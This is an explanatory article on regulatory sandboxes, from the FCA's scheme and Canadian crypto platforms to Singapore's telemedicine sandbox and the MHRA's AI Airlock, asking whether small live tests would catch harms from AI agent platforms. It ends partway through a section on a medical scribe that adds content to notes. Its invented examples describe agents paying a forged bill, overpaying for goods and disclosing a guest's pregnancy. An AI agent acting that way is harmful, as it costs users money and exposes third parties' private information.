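# Regulatory sandboxes for autonomous AI agent platforms

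## What regulatory sandboxes are and what agent platforms do

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a regulator supervises selected firms while they test a new product, often with some rules relaxed. The tests usually involve a small number of real customers. The firm learns whether its product works and whether people want it, and the regulator gets an early look at a product its rules may not fit. Financial regulators ran the first sandboxes, and other authorities have copied the idea for self-driving cars, legal services and artificial intelligence (AI). Platforms on which AI agents pay, shop or socialise for their users are among the newest products that a regulator might want to see tested on a small scale first. Whether a small test would reveal the harm such a platform could do depends largely on how the test works.

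### Origin and spread

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) credits the idea of a regulatory sandbox to Sir Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of new drugs. The Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, whether a version for finance was feasible. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (November 2015) concluded that it was, and described a "safe space" where businesses could try out products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The scheme opened in 2016, and firms had until 8 July to apply for the first cohort, the group that would enter together (FCA, *Financial Conduct Authority’s regulatory sandbox opens to applications*).

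A drug company must run trials before it can sell a drug, but a sandbox is voluntary, and a firm that can get an ordinary licence may skip it. The FCA's main purpose also differed from that of drug trials, because it wanted to increase competition. It hoped for quicker and cheaper launches, easier access to investors' money and more new products on the market. It also hoped that working with firms early would build consumer safeguards into products before they reached a mass market. Only this last aim bears on catching harm, and Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a sceptical review of the first ten years, points out that the others chiefly benefit the firms.

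Other countries followed quickly. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) identified 73 sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions, and a brief from the same month (World Bank, 2020) dated more than half of the financial ones to 2018 and 2019. The latest count, from July 2026, is 263 sandboxes in 93 countries, 90 of them for AI (Datasphere Initiative, *AI sandboxes and the private sector*, 2026). The Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that works on data governance, counts AI sandboxes whether or not a regulator is involved, and its *Bridging governance and growth* lists only 46 of the 90 as regulatory. Others offer technical testing or computing infrastructure, or mix the two.

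On 4 December 2026, the member states of the European Union agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes. They include procedures to suspend or end experiments that could cause harm, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are not binding. In October, *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) had already described the European Commission's September proposal as non-binding.

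### One firm's path through a test

Suppose a start-up without a licence wants to test its investment recommendation software on a few hundred savers before it pays for one. It applies to the FCA, which at first ran two six-month test periods a year and now takes applications at any time. The FCA considers whether the product belongs to financial services, is really new and would benefit consumers, and whether the firm needs a sandbox and is ready to test. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, an applicant's case is weaker if it can answer its question without a live test.

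The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the timetable. A first sift takes two to three weeks. A panel of senior staff then takes eight to twelve weeks to accept or reject the proposal, and there is no appeal. If the panel accepts, the start-up gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare. In that time, the start-up and the FCA agree on how many customers will take part, what the firm will measure, what it will report and which safeguards it will put in place.

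The FCA considered several general ways to protect customers, including limiting tests to people who gave informed consent, as in a clinical trial, and making every firm prove that it had the money to cover any loss. It preferred to decide case by case. One of its worries about informed consent was that the results might not hold for ordinary customers, because cautious people would stay out and those who took part would know they were in a test.

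The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) mentions safeguards used in sandbox tests, including extra capital, attempts by security testers to break into a firm's systems, and review of automated advice by a qualified adviser. One firm sent each customer an automated report at once, but told customers not to act on it until a second message confirmed that an adviser had found it suitable. This let the firm test its software with real customers while an adviser could catch bad recommendations before anyone acted on them. If nobody counts the adviser's corrections in such a test, the software will look more reliable than it is. Every firm must also write an exit plan so that it can end the test at any point with little harm to customers.

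Our start-up now needs a licence for the test. Another version of the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* allows six to twelve months for this step. The start-up then launches to no more customers than its plan permits, tests for around six months, and reports to its case officer as agreed. It submits a final report on the results within three months of finishing.

At the end of the test, called the exit, the start-up applies to have the limits on its licence lifted if the test went well. Exit can also mean continued restrictions, a longer test or closure. Under the 2015 plan, the FCA reviews the final report, and the firm then decides whether to offer the product to everyone. A start-up that decides to do so still needs the FCA to lift its limits. An established bank with full permission does not need this further step, unless its product depends on a rule that the FCA has set aside.

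### The regulator's tools

Providing financial services in the UK without authorisation is a criminal offence, and the FCA (2016) listed this first among the barriers to testing. Firms can test legally under restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the test and has entry requirements in proportion to the test's size. The FCA used this tool more than any other in the sandbox's first year, so the typical participant had a small licence with rules attached. The FCA's current guide for applicants, *Regulatory Sandbox*, states that the scheme "is not regulatory exempt", contrary to the popular picture of a zone without rules.

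Individual guidance suits a firm that cannot tell how a rule applies to its product. The FCA explains how it would interpret the rule in the circumstances of that test, and a firm that follows the explanation can count on the FCA not to punish it. The FCA's "informal steer" offers less protection, since a firm follows it at its own risk and the FCA may change its mind.

A waiver is a regulator's decision that a named rule will not apply to a named firm for a set time. It is the FCA's only tool for allowing a test that would otherwise break a rule. According to the 2015 plan, the FCA can legally grant a waiver only if the rule is unduly burdensome for the firm or fails to serve its purpose, and if lifting it would not set back the FCA's own objectives. The FCA cannot waive national or international law. Because a firm cannot breach a rule it no longer has to follow, the FCA warned that a waiver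 might weaken a customer's claim before the Financial Ombudsman, who settles disputes with firms, or narrow the cover from the national compensation scheme.

If neither guidance nor a waiver is enough, the FCA can issue a no-action letter stating that it does not intend to take enforcement action over the conduct the letter describes. The letter lasts only as long as the test and covers only the FCA's own disciplinary powers, so customers can still sue. In the 2015 plan, the FCA also kept the right to end the test.

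Ahern reports that commentators and regulators disagree about how far a sandbox should relax rules. All of these tools give firms relief from rules or certainty about them, so they matter most to firms inside the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a regulator's permission and those that do not. Firms outside it have much less reason to ask for them.

### Live tests, synthetic data and software sandboxes

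Firms can test a product live, with real customers and real consequences, or they can run it in simulation or on synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble real ones. The FCA offers live testing through its regulatory sandbox and the alternative through its Digital Sandbox, an online workspace. The Digital Sandbox is for early-stage firms that may not be ready for live customers, according to the FCA's *Digital Sandbox explainer video transcript*. The FCA piloted it in 2020. By the time it became permanent in August 2023, it held over 200 synthetic, public or anonymised data sets, according to Carter's *FCA Making Its Digital Sandbox Permanent to Help Drive Innovation*.

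Synthetic tests are attractive because nobody can lose money in them. But synthetic data contain only the customers, mistakes and frauds that their makers thought to include or found in the records they imitated. Nobody in the data misreads a screen, loses patience or invents a new scam. A product that fails on synthetic data probably has a real fault, but passing is only weak evidence of what will happen when people use it. A regulator who wants to know that will eventually need a live test.

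The terminology is even less clear for AI products, because European projects use "AI sandbox" for two different things. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, distinguish technical sandboxes, where engineers measure properties such as accuracy, bias and robustness, from regulatory sandboxes, where a firm works with an authority on what the law requires of it.

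In computer security, where the term is older, a sandbox is a sealed compartment in which a program can run without reaching the files, network or other programs outside. Web browsers, for example, run each site's code in one. An agent can run inside a software sandbox for years without a regulator supervising it or knowing that the sandbox exists. For a regulatory sandbox to test an agent live, the agent has to reach outside its software compartment and spend real money or message real people.

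### Agents and the platforms they act on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or buying things, without a person approving each step. If a user asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon, an agent with the user's card details books one, whereas a chatbot only lists some options.

An agent platform is a service on which many AI agents act for users or deal with one another. Three kinds matter here, and they differ in what an agent can do and who could be harmed.

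On a payment platform, a user connects a bank account and an agent pays household bills from it as they arrive by email. If a fraudster sends a convincing gas bill and the agent pays it, the account holder loses that money, and the landlord may go unpaid if rent is due the next morning.

On a commerce platform, agents buy and sell for people. For example, a parent asks for a second-hand pram under £150, and the agent searches the listings, negotiates with the sellers' agents and pays. The parent may end up with a pram with faulty brakes, and the seller could lose money if their agent sells it for far less than it is worth.

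On a social platform, agents post, comment and write to one another on their users' behalf. An agent arranging a birthday dinner with the agents of several friends might explain the choice of restaurant by mentioning that one guest is pregnant, which she had told only the host. If she never joined the platform, a consent form for its users would not protect her.

### Four conditions for catching a harm early

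A test catches a harm before the product spreads only if the harm occurs during the test, somebody notices it, the firm or the regulator acts on it before the wider launch, and the fix lasts after the product leaves the sandbox. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. The examples here are invented.

1. *The harm occurs during the test.* A payment platform runs a six-month test with 300 customers. Fraudsters will forge bills to fool its agents once there are enough agents to make the work pay, and 300 are not enough. The first forgery arrives a year after the national launch.
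2. *Somebody notices.* Shopping agents on a commerce platform pay about 4% more than their users would have paid. No user sees the price that he or she could have got, so nobody complains, and complaints are all that the firm reports to the regulator.
3. *The firm or the regulator acts before the wider launch.* In the fourth month of a test, a case officer reads in the logs that agents on a social platform are passing on details of people's health. The firm promises to deal with the matter in its final report, which is due three months after the test ends. It opens to the public in the first week.
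4. *The harm stays fixed after exit.* A payment agent sends money to a stranger during the test, and the firm responds by making users confirm every new payee. The firm leaves the sandbox with a full licence. A year later it drops the confirmation step because customers find it a nuisance.

The first two conditions make a clean result hard to interpret. If a test records no harm, the product may be safe, or the harm may have needed more users, more time or better measurement to appear. A regulator who spots a danger on an application form and turns the firm away has protected the public, but without any help from a live test. Much the same is true of a safeguard that blocks a harm everyone had foreseen. The distinctive benefit of a live test is that it can reveal harms that nobody had foreseen, or that people had thought too small or too unlikely to matter. Ideally, the records of past sandboxes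 would include such cases.

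## Whether financial sandboxes have caught harms early

The published records of financial sandboxes contain very few cases in which a live test revealed an unforeseen harm. Most of the evidence is about how the participating firms fared, so it doesn't show whether the tests protected anyone. The most informative work on how regulators handled risks to customers comes from Canada, where regulators reduced one serious danger but acted late on others.

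### The FCA's own figures

In the sandbox's first year, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50. Nine of these never ran a test, some because they could not reach an agreement with a partner they needed. The other 41 had tested or were still testing when the FCA reviewed the scheme in October 2017. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of all its services for innovative firms, reports that the sandbox had accepted 172 of 629 applications (27%) by the end of 2023.

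The FCA rejects some applicants because their product is not new enough or does not need a live test, and others withdraw. The totals do not separate these reasons, so the low acceptance rate does not show whether the FCA turns dangerous products away.

There were fewer than 172 live tests, because many accepted firms never tested. Among the sectors for which the FCA gives a figure, the share of accepted firms that tested ranges from 25% in fund tokenisation (issuing shares in an investment fund as digital tokens) to 67% in financial inclusion. In retail lending, 36% of the 35 accepted firms had tested by the end of 2023, or about 13 firms. Thirteen small tests, each of a different product, would probably miss a harm that affects one borrower in ten thousand.

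Most of the FCA's measures of success concern getting to market. By the 2017 review, three quarters of the first cohort had completed their tests, and about 90% of those firms were heading for a wider launch. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) gives a survival rate of 76% for the first cohort after about two years, compared with 57% for unsuccessful applicants to the same cohort. The FCA had chosen the first group partly because they were ready to test, so they might well have lasted longer even without the sandbox. Survival is also a poor guide to safety, because a lender can stay in business for years by overcharging people, and a sandbox that caught many harmful products would put some of its own firms out of business.

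In 2017, the FCA gave three indicators of consumer protection: every test had kept to the standard safeguards, the FCA had helped firms design additional ones, and one firm had used its exit plan successfully. That firm stopped because too few customers signed up. None of these indicators measures how many customers lost money, complained or narrowly escaped harm. The FCA also reported that about a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort changed their business model significantly before launch. Some of those changes may have removed a danger to customers, but the FCA did not describe them individually and listed them as evidence that the sandbox helps products reach the market.

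The FCA acknowledged some of these gaps in 2019. It said that isolating the effect of its support was "very challenging", since it often had no clear comparison group, and it did not have enough evidence to claim that supported firms went on to treat customers more fairly. It had, however, inspected two automated advice providers that had used its Advice Unit, a guidance service separate from the sandbox. Supervisors assessed a sample of the firms' recommendations and were broadly satisfied, but wanted clearer explanations of why the advice was suitable and better compliance with cost disclosure rules. Inspecting every sandbox firm this way a year or two after exit would reveal far more about harm than survival rates do.

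### Problems and safeguards in British tests

The example in the FCA's reviews that comes closest to catching a harm early is a test of automated debt advice. An experienced adviser was present when each customer used the software and could correct a recommendation before the customer received it. The firm could then change the algorithm to match. This is a good design because it tests the software on real people's debts and lets the firm fix errors before launch. But the FCA did not publish how many recommendations the adviser changed or what was wrong with them, so readers cannot tell whether the test caught a serious fault, or any fault at all.

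Several other firms tested sending money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and then into the destination's currency. One of them converted pounds into South African rand in less than an hour, at prices 5% to 50% below the best alternative. The tests also showed that transfer times were unpredictable, that the digital currencies changed in value during transfers, and that there were not always enough exchanges on which to convert them. The FCA warned that firms would have to manage these risks carefully if they offered the service more widely. In many of these tests, it required the firm to guarantee a full refund if a customer's money went missing. The guarantee would protect later customers only if the firm kept it after leaving the sandbox, and the FCA did not report whether any firms did.

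Other safeguards came from reading the business plan. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value without interest. A run of failed sales could have left the firm unable to make these loans, so the FCA made it hold extra capital. Laka, which insures bicycles, charges customers at the end of each month based on their combined claims. As the FCA describes it, Laka introduced a cap on premiums as part of its plan for the test, so customers would know the most they could owe after a bad month. Laka now has a licence without restrictions.

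These are real improvements, but the firms and the FCA could have made them without a live test. Allen quotes a 2019 report by the office of the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing. The British cases fit that conclusion fairly well.

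A stronger case for live testing is the British trial of variable recurring payments, which let a customer approve a series of payments to the same recipient once instead of approving each one. The body that set up Britain's open banking system, through which banks share customers' data and accept payment instructions from other firms, tested these payments in the sandbox. According to the FCA, that body gathered evidence on how well customers understood the payments and used the test to develop consumer protection guidelines for them. It then designed a version for general use, and the nine largest banking groups had to let customers use it to move money out of their current accounts. The FCA does not name any misunderstanding that the test uncovered, so it is hard to tell whether the guidelines addressed an observed problem or an expected one.

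A sandbox test can measure effects on customers if it is designed to do so. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app that used automated rules to help people save, and they worked with the FCA's behavioural economists beforehand to make sure the results would be statistically significant. The FCA reported that customers in the trial saved around 20% more than similar people outside it. The same comparison could have tested for harm, for example whether automatic saving pushed more people into their overdrafts.

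### What the studies of funding can show

The best-known independent evidence on the UK sandbox is about funding. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms raised 15% more capital after entering and were 50% more likely to raise any. Entry also had statistically significant positive effects on survival and patenting.

The study compares cohorts that entered the sandbox at different times. For example, if one start-up entered in 2016 and a similar one in 2018, only the first had been exposed to the sandbox in 2017. If investors were generous to all financial start-ups that year, both firms would have gained, so a gap between them is more likely to come from the sandbox. This is better evidence of an effect than the FCA's comparison of accepted and rejected applicants, because it does not assume that the rejected firms were comparable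 to the accepted ones.

Even so, the study measures only outcomes for firms. Investors fund companies that they expect to be profitable, and a product that makes money from confused customers can attract them as easily as a good one. A patent shows that an idea is new, but a new idea can still be harmful. The study itself states that its results "do not necessarily imply that sandboxes are unambiguously welfare-enhancing", a passage that Allen quotes. Finding out whether consumers were better off would require data on prices, losses and complaints for customers of sandbox firms and for comparable customers elsewhere.

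Allen also notes that Cornelli and colleagues did not rule out that firms raised the extra capital because investors treat admission as a stamp of approval. Customers may do so too. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) quote interviews by the consultancy Deloitte in which firms reported that acceptance made them more credible with investors and customers. A customer who trusts a firm because the FCA admitted it may check the product less carefully, and a hidden fault could then do more harm.

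### Canadian platforms for trading cryptoassets

Canada's provinces each regulate their own securities markets and coordinate through the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA). Provincial regulators relied heavily on sandboxes to work out how to regulate online platforms where customers trade and store cryptoassets. *Sandbox Fictions*, by University of Ottawa law professor Sarro, examines how they supervised these platforms inside the sandbox and after the platforms had nominally left it. The study is valuable because it follows what regulators did about risks to customers.

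He credits the regulators with one substantial success. Their terms reduced the greatest danger on such a platform, which is that its managers steal customers' money or fail to look after it. The collapses of the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX in 2019 and of FTX in 2022 illustrated this danger. The regulators did less well on other risks. They tended to act either when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities firms, or after it had caused harm "serious enough to turn a public spotlight on regulators' apparent inaction". Custody was a risk of the first kind, since regulators already knew about brokers who misuse their clients' assets.

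In February 2023, the CSA (2023) announced tougher commitments for platforms that were operating while they waited for registration, citing the recent insolvencies of FTX, Celsius, Voyager, BlockFi and Genesis. Regulators did not need a sandbox to learn from these bankruptcies, which were front-page news. On a generous reading, though, they applied the lesson before a platform under their supervision failed in the same way.

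Sarro's other main finding is that regulators kept using waivers written for each firm long after the sandbox stage was over. Platforms had a reason to enter the sandbox because securities law prohibited much of what they did unless they registered or obtained an exemption, and the waivers let them operate. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating in Canada on individual terms, which sometimes differed from one platform to the next without any public explanation. The terms also did not always match what regulators expected in practice. In 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, although they had suggested in public that the terms did not allow it.

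Regulators also repeatedly amended decisions for firms outside crypto. The CSA's list of firms from its former sandbox includes an October 2016 decision for AngelList, an online platform for investing in start-ups, and amended versions from June 2018 and March 2019.

Regulators have since begun to phase out the interim arrangements for crypto platforms. In August 2024, the CSA stopped offering the time-limited "restricted dealer" registration and told new platforms to apply for a fuller one. *Crypto Businesses*, a register kept by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), listed 14 platforms in September 2025. Eight were still restricted dealers, one of them on condition that it wind down the business that needed registration. Five had become investment dealers, and all 14 had individual exemptions. Ontario was still issuing exemption decisions in August 2026, when Blakes' *Trading in Stablecoins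 in Canada* (2026) described one that opened a new way to trade stablecoins without Canadian registration.

An OSC compliance review of six restricted dealers provides a check on Sarro's account. The desk review began in February 2023, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, and the OSC published its detailed findings on protections for individual clients in December 2024.

The simplest protection, an annual purchase limit, worked. For most cryptoassets other than bitcoin and a few others, an ordinary client in Ontario could buy no more than C$30,000 worth in a year, after subtracting sales. The OSC found no platform that had let a client exceed the limit.

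Protections that needed judgement worked much less well. Platforms that did not have to judge each trade had to decide, before opening an account, whether trading was appropriate for the client, considering the client's knowledge, finances and appetite for risk. The OSC found a "tick box" approach in which a platform did not follow up contradictory answers, and some platforms relied on old information. As a result, some people had accounts that were inappropriate for them.

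Four of the six platforms also had to set each client a loss limit, the amount the client could afford to lose. As losses grew, the platform was supposed to warn the client and then take stronger steps. One purpose was to deter clients from gambling to win their money back. The OSC found many limits that ignored most of the client's circumstances, and some that depended on market movements, such as a 20% fall in the price of bitcoin. Some platforms did nothing useful when a client passed the limit, and the client kept trading.

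The purchase cap held because it was a single number that software could enforce by refusing the next order. To apply the loss limit, which failed, a firm had to form an opinion about a customer's finances and then discourage someone who wanted to trade. A sandbox condition that relies on firms in this way is likely to need regular inspection.

The review supports Sarro's point that practice came to differ from the written terms. It also qualifies his account slightly, because the regulator found the problem through a routine inspection instead of a scandal. But the inspection came late, since Ontario had at least one restricted dealer by August 2021, 18 months before the desk review began, and these platforms were already open to the general public. The OSC did not report how much clients had lost in the meantime.

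### American letters and the cross-border trial

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau chose to watch for discrimination when it gave its first no-action letter in 2017. The letter went to Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning and unusual data, such as applicants' education, to judge credit risk. Upstart agreed to compare its model's approvals and interest rates with those of a conventional model, including for women, older people and members of ethnic minorities. In August 2019 the bureau announced that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the conventional model, at average interest rates 16% lower, and that the comparisons between groups showed no disparity that called for further analysis. The figures came from Upstart, but the company and the bureau had at least agreed in advance on what to measure and what to compare it with.

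In September 2019 the bureau published a policy for its own sandbox, which Knight and Mitchell (2023) cite. Under that policy it approved a product from Payactiv that lets workers draw earned wages before payday. That approval and Upstart's letter both ended in June 2022. Payactiv asked to end its approval after the bureau objected to public statements that wrongly implied an official endorsement, an example of the stamp-of-approval problem. Upstart asked to be released because it wanted to change its model without waiting for the bureau to review the changes. Monitoring under the letter therefore stopped just as Upstart was about to make changes the bureau had not examined. The bureau withdrew the 2019 policies in September 2022.

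Regulators have also tried to run tests in several countries at once. The Global Financial Innovation Network, an association of financial regulators, opened applications for its first full cohort in October 2020. Firms had to meet the criteria of every country where they wanted to test. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. When she wrote in 2025, there had been no second cohort. The difficulty of starting tests matters for any product that operates across borders, but so few firms reached testing that the trial offers almost no evidence on whether a cross-border test would catch a harm.

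### Allen and the FCA on the same evidence

The FCA concluded in 2019 that its innovation programme appeared to be working when judged against its original objectives. Allen finds that much the same evidence shows benefits for the firms but doesn't show whether anyone else gained. They disagree mostly about what a sandbox is for. The FCA set out to increase competition, and its figures on authorisation times, investment and launches are relevant to that aim. Allen asks whether the public got enough in return for looser rules.

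Allen has the stronger argument on catching harm, because the FCA's evidence on consumer protection describes the safeguards it put in place rather than their results. But she overstates her case a little. The HSBC trial measured a gain for customers, and the money transfer tests found lower prices, although neither result shows whether customers gained overall. Sarro, whose work she relies on, found that customers' assets were safer. Her description of regulators rolling back rules also fits Britain only loosely, since the typical British participant had a licence with restrictions.

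I would not treat the British record as evidence of failure, though, and neither should anyone deciding whether to copy the scheme.

The evidence is missing, but the FCA could supply much of it because every firm that finishes a test submits a final report. Publishing the problems in those reports, the corrections that followed and the state of each product two years later would do much to show whether sandboxes catch harms early. Some gaps would remain because firms that choose to enter a sandbox may differ from those that don't. More data would not change the conclusion that the loss limits in Canada failed.

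### The cases against the four conditions

In the table, "unknown" means there is no published evidence either way, and "no" means there is evidence of failure. No case has a clear "yes" on all four conditions. Regulators know least about the fourth, because few have checked on a safeguard after exit.

| Case | Harm occurred during the test | Somebody noticed | Action came before wider launch | Fix lasted after exit |
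|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK automated debt advice | Unknown | An adviser was there to check | Firm could correct the algorithm | Unknown |
| UK transfers through digital currency | Weaknesses appeared; losses unknown | Yes | Refund guarantees in many tests | Unknown |
| UK house-sale guarantee | Unknown; risk foreseen | Yes, before the test | Yes, extra capital | Unknown |
| Laka's bicycle insurance | Unknown; risk foreseen | Yes, before the test | Yes, a cap on premiums | Unknown |
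| UK variable recurring payments | Unknown | Test examined customers' understanding | Yes, guidelines | Unknown |
| Canadian platforms, theft or loss of assets | Yes, at other platforms | Yes, after collapses | No, platforms were already open | Risk reduced |
| Canadian platforms, excessive trading losses | Yes | Yes, on inspection | No | No, some limits had no effect |
| Upstart's lending model | None found | Firm measured for discrimination | Not needed | Monitoring under the letter ended in 2022 |
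| Cross-border trial | Unknown; two live tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

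## Whether health sandboxes have caught harms early

A Singapore clinic called MaNaDr took part in a government telemedicine sandbox that closed in 2021 with no major safety problems reported. In 2024 the clinic lost its licence over very short video consultations, one of which lasted one second. The contrast between what the regulator saw during the test and what happened later is sharper than in any of the financial cases. British tests of medical AI have been better at finding faults, including some in a product that doctors were already using, but the AI in those tests did not influence anyone's care.

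### Singapore's telemedicine sandbox

In 2018, Singapore's law on clinics did not cover doctors who treated patients by video. The health ministry wanted to work with the firms before writing rules for them, so it opened a sandbox on 18 April with two providers, WhiteCoat and RingMD. The scheme covered only consultations in which a doctor diagnoses or treats a patient remotely, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *MOH Launches First Regulatory Sandbox to Support Development of Telemedicine* (2018). The ministry planned to license such services once the sandbox had succeeded. Four more firms joined on 7 September, according to Baker McKenzie's *Healthcare Newsletter* (2018). One was MaNaDr, which offered video consultations and home visits.

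The sandbox ran for almost three years, far longer than a typical FCA test. The ministry worked with the firms and interviewed doctors and patients, and the rules that came out of this show which risks it had in mind:

- A doctor might not know who was on the call, or might miss something that would be obvious in person. The ministry wanted live video, so that doctors could confirm patients' identity and look for visible signs of illness.
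- If a patient collapsed during a call, the doctor might not know where to send an ambulance. Doctors therefore had to ask for the patient's exact location at the start.
- Some patients need a physical examination. Providers had to have a procedure for sending them to a clinic.
- Many doctors had never practised this way, so the ministry built a free online course from what it had learned. Over 6,200 people had completed it by February 2021.

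The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Voluntary Listing of Direct Telemedicine Service Providers* (2021) reported that 11 providers had carried out over 40,000 consultations with "no major patient safety issues or complaints reported". The ministry closed the sandbox that month. The ministry's rules are sensible, and it developed them with people who were doing the work.

With licensing still a year away, the ministry published a voluntary list of providers whose doctors had taken the course and who declared that they followed its rules. Close to 500 were already on it. Providers had a financial reason to join, because from April 2021 only those listed could claim certain public subsidies for treating chronic conditions by video. The ministry had worked closely with 11 firms but now relied on the declarations of hundreds. The law firm Sidley explained that the coming licence would apply to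 doctors and to organisations that manage their care, but not to companies that only supply the technology.

### What the ministry found at MaNaDr

On 16 August 2024, Singapore's Ministry of Health ordered MaNaDr, by then a licensed clinic, to stop seeing patients remotely. In October, the ministry reported in *Regulatory Action Against MaNaDr Clinic and Doctors Involved In Potential Professional Misconduct* (2024) that a very large number of video calls had lasted a minute or less and still ended with a prescription and a medical certificate, which excuses a patient from work. Some patients had collected several certificates within about a month. Some case notes were almost empty, while others contained more detail than such a short call could explain.

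The ministry referred 41 doctors to the Singapore Medical Council, which disciplines the profession. Thirteen of them had jobs in public healthcare and were working for MaNaDr without their employers' permission, most while on duty. Seven were dismissed and five had already left.

The Singapore Ministry of Health revoked MaNaDr's licence on 20 December, after giving it a chance to respond. The ministry's *Revocation of MaNaDr Clinic Pte Ltd’s Licence to Provide Outpatient Medical Services* (2024) reports over 100,000 calls of a minute or less in one sampled month. The ministry blamed a culture of disregard for clinical and ethical standards and a lack of internal controls.

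The ministry documented care that doctors could not have given properly in the time, along with prescriptions and certificates that may have had no medical basis. A telemedicine sandbox should look for problems like these, even though the ministry did not report any patient injuries.

### Why the sandbox did not reveal it

Perhaps the harm did not occur during the test, in which case the sandbox failed the first of the four conditions. The 11 firms together handled 40,000 consultations in 34 months, or about 1,200 a month. MaNaDr's short calls alone later reached more than 80 times that monthly total. A clinic with a few patients a day has little reason to hurry them, and people who want an easy certificate have to hear about a clinic before they can use it.

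It is also possible that doctors were already cutting consultations short and nobody noticed. The ministry's clean result covered only reported safety problems and complaints, and a patient who gets a day off work after a 30-second call is unlikely to complain. Complaints are a weak signal. In 2024 the ministry received 59 about telemedicine, concerning 20 operators. Even if all 59 had been about short calls at MaNaDr in the sampled month, that would be less than one complaint for every 1,600 such calls. At that rate, if a twentieth of the sandbox's consultations had been equally short, they would have led to about one complaint in three years.

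A third explanation is that growth changed people's incentives. Firms in the sandbox hoped for a licence and knew the ministry was watching them. Later, MaNaDr used doctors who were supposed to be working elsewhere at the time, and a doctor in the middle of a hospital shift has a reason to keep a call short. The pandemic had also made remote care ordinary. This explanation fits the facts well, but it remains a guess about motives because the ministry's announcements don't cover how MaNaDr paid its doctors or when the short calls began.

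MaNaDr could not have made 100,000 short calls a month inside the sandbox, so growth must account for the scale of the problem. Public records don't show whether the practice started there on a small scale, because the ministry has not published call lengths or certificates per patient for MaNaDr's time in the sandbox. If those logs still exist, a few days of analysis would probably show whether it did.

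The ministry did not report how many very short calls ended in a prescription. The rules it gave as examples covered how a consultation should begin and what should follow it, but not how much time the doctor spent. The live video rule did little to address this, because even a one-second call would meet it. The count would have been easy to collect, and the ministry could have kept collecting it after the sandbox closed.

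### The ministry's defence

Janil Puthucheary, a minister in the health ministry, answered questions in Parliament on 7 January 2025. Lee reported in *MOH investigates 8 telehealth providers for lapses* that the ministry had investigated or was investigating eight telemedicine providers and had acted against three, including MaNaDr. The ministry briefly suspended one of the other two and gave the other a stern warning.

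Puthucheary argued that any new way of delivering a service will attract abuse, especially at first, and that enforcement makes good practice normal over time. He also pointed out that a short call can be appropriate, for example with a regular patient, and that people can get dubious certificates in person too.

This argument has some merit, because without a licensing law the ministry would have had no telemedicine licence to revoke. The sandbox also seems to have helped with enforcement, since one of the breaches under investigation was a failure to use live video with first-time patients, a rule that came out of the sandbox. And the ministry could reasonably say that it set up the sandbox to write workable rules, not to guarantee that every participant would always behave well.

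The sandbox was supposed to be the initial period, yet MaNaDr had entered it six years before the stop order, and the ministry acted only once the clinic was making short calls on a very large scale. Licensing and enforcement eventually stopped the practice, but not as early as a regulator would want from a test.

### Britain's AI Airlock

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI that counts as a medical device, in spring 2024. The Airlock's main purpose is to find where existing rules do not fit such products. Eleven products had gone through it by May 2026.

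The MHRA uses three kinds of test. In a simulation workshop, regulators, doctors and engineers discuss how a product would behave in invented situations. In a virtual test, the firm runs the product on controlled data. In a "real-world" test, the firm runs the product in its intended setting but does not use the output in decisions about patients. For the second phase, the MHRA defined real-world testing as the use of past or synthetic data. None of these is a live test in the sense used so far, and four of the seven products in the second phase went through only a workshop.

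Forty firms applied for the MHRA's AI Airlock pilot and four finished it. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a fault that testing found and one firm then largely fixed. AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions from official clinical guidelines. The first version never invented an answer, but it gave no usable answer to 35 of 413 questions (8.5%), partly because it had no access to drug information. After AutoMedica added drug information, the failures fell to 5 of 436. The newer version also invented nothing, while ChatGPT-4o, a general chatbot used for comparison, produced 23 hallucinations (plausible but false or unsupported statements) in 436 answers.

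Zero errors in 436 is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. The remaining gaps were also rather odd. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needed a referral, but had no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". Doctors phrase questions in many ways, so a larger test would probably have found more cases like this.

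A bigger limitation is that the error rates are the firms' own results. During the pilot, the MHRA did not review the firms' technical files or have access to their test data. It considered this appropriate for an exercise meant to explore problems with the rules.

### An AI scribe that went beyond its job

The latest published results are in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (July 2026). The most useful are for TORTUS, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. It was already in use in British clinics as a device in the lowest risk class, which lets makers certify their own devices. TORTUS is meant to record what was said, and the firm wanted to know how often it added something that could affect a diagnosis or treatment.

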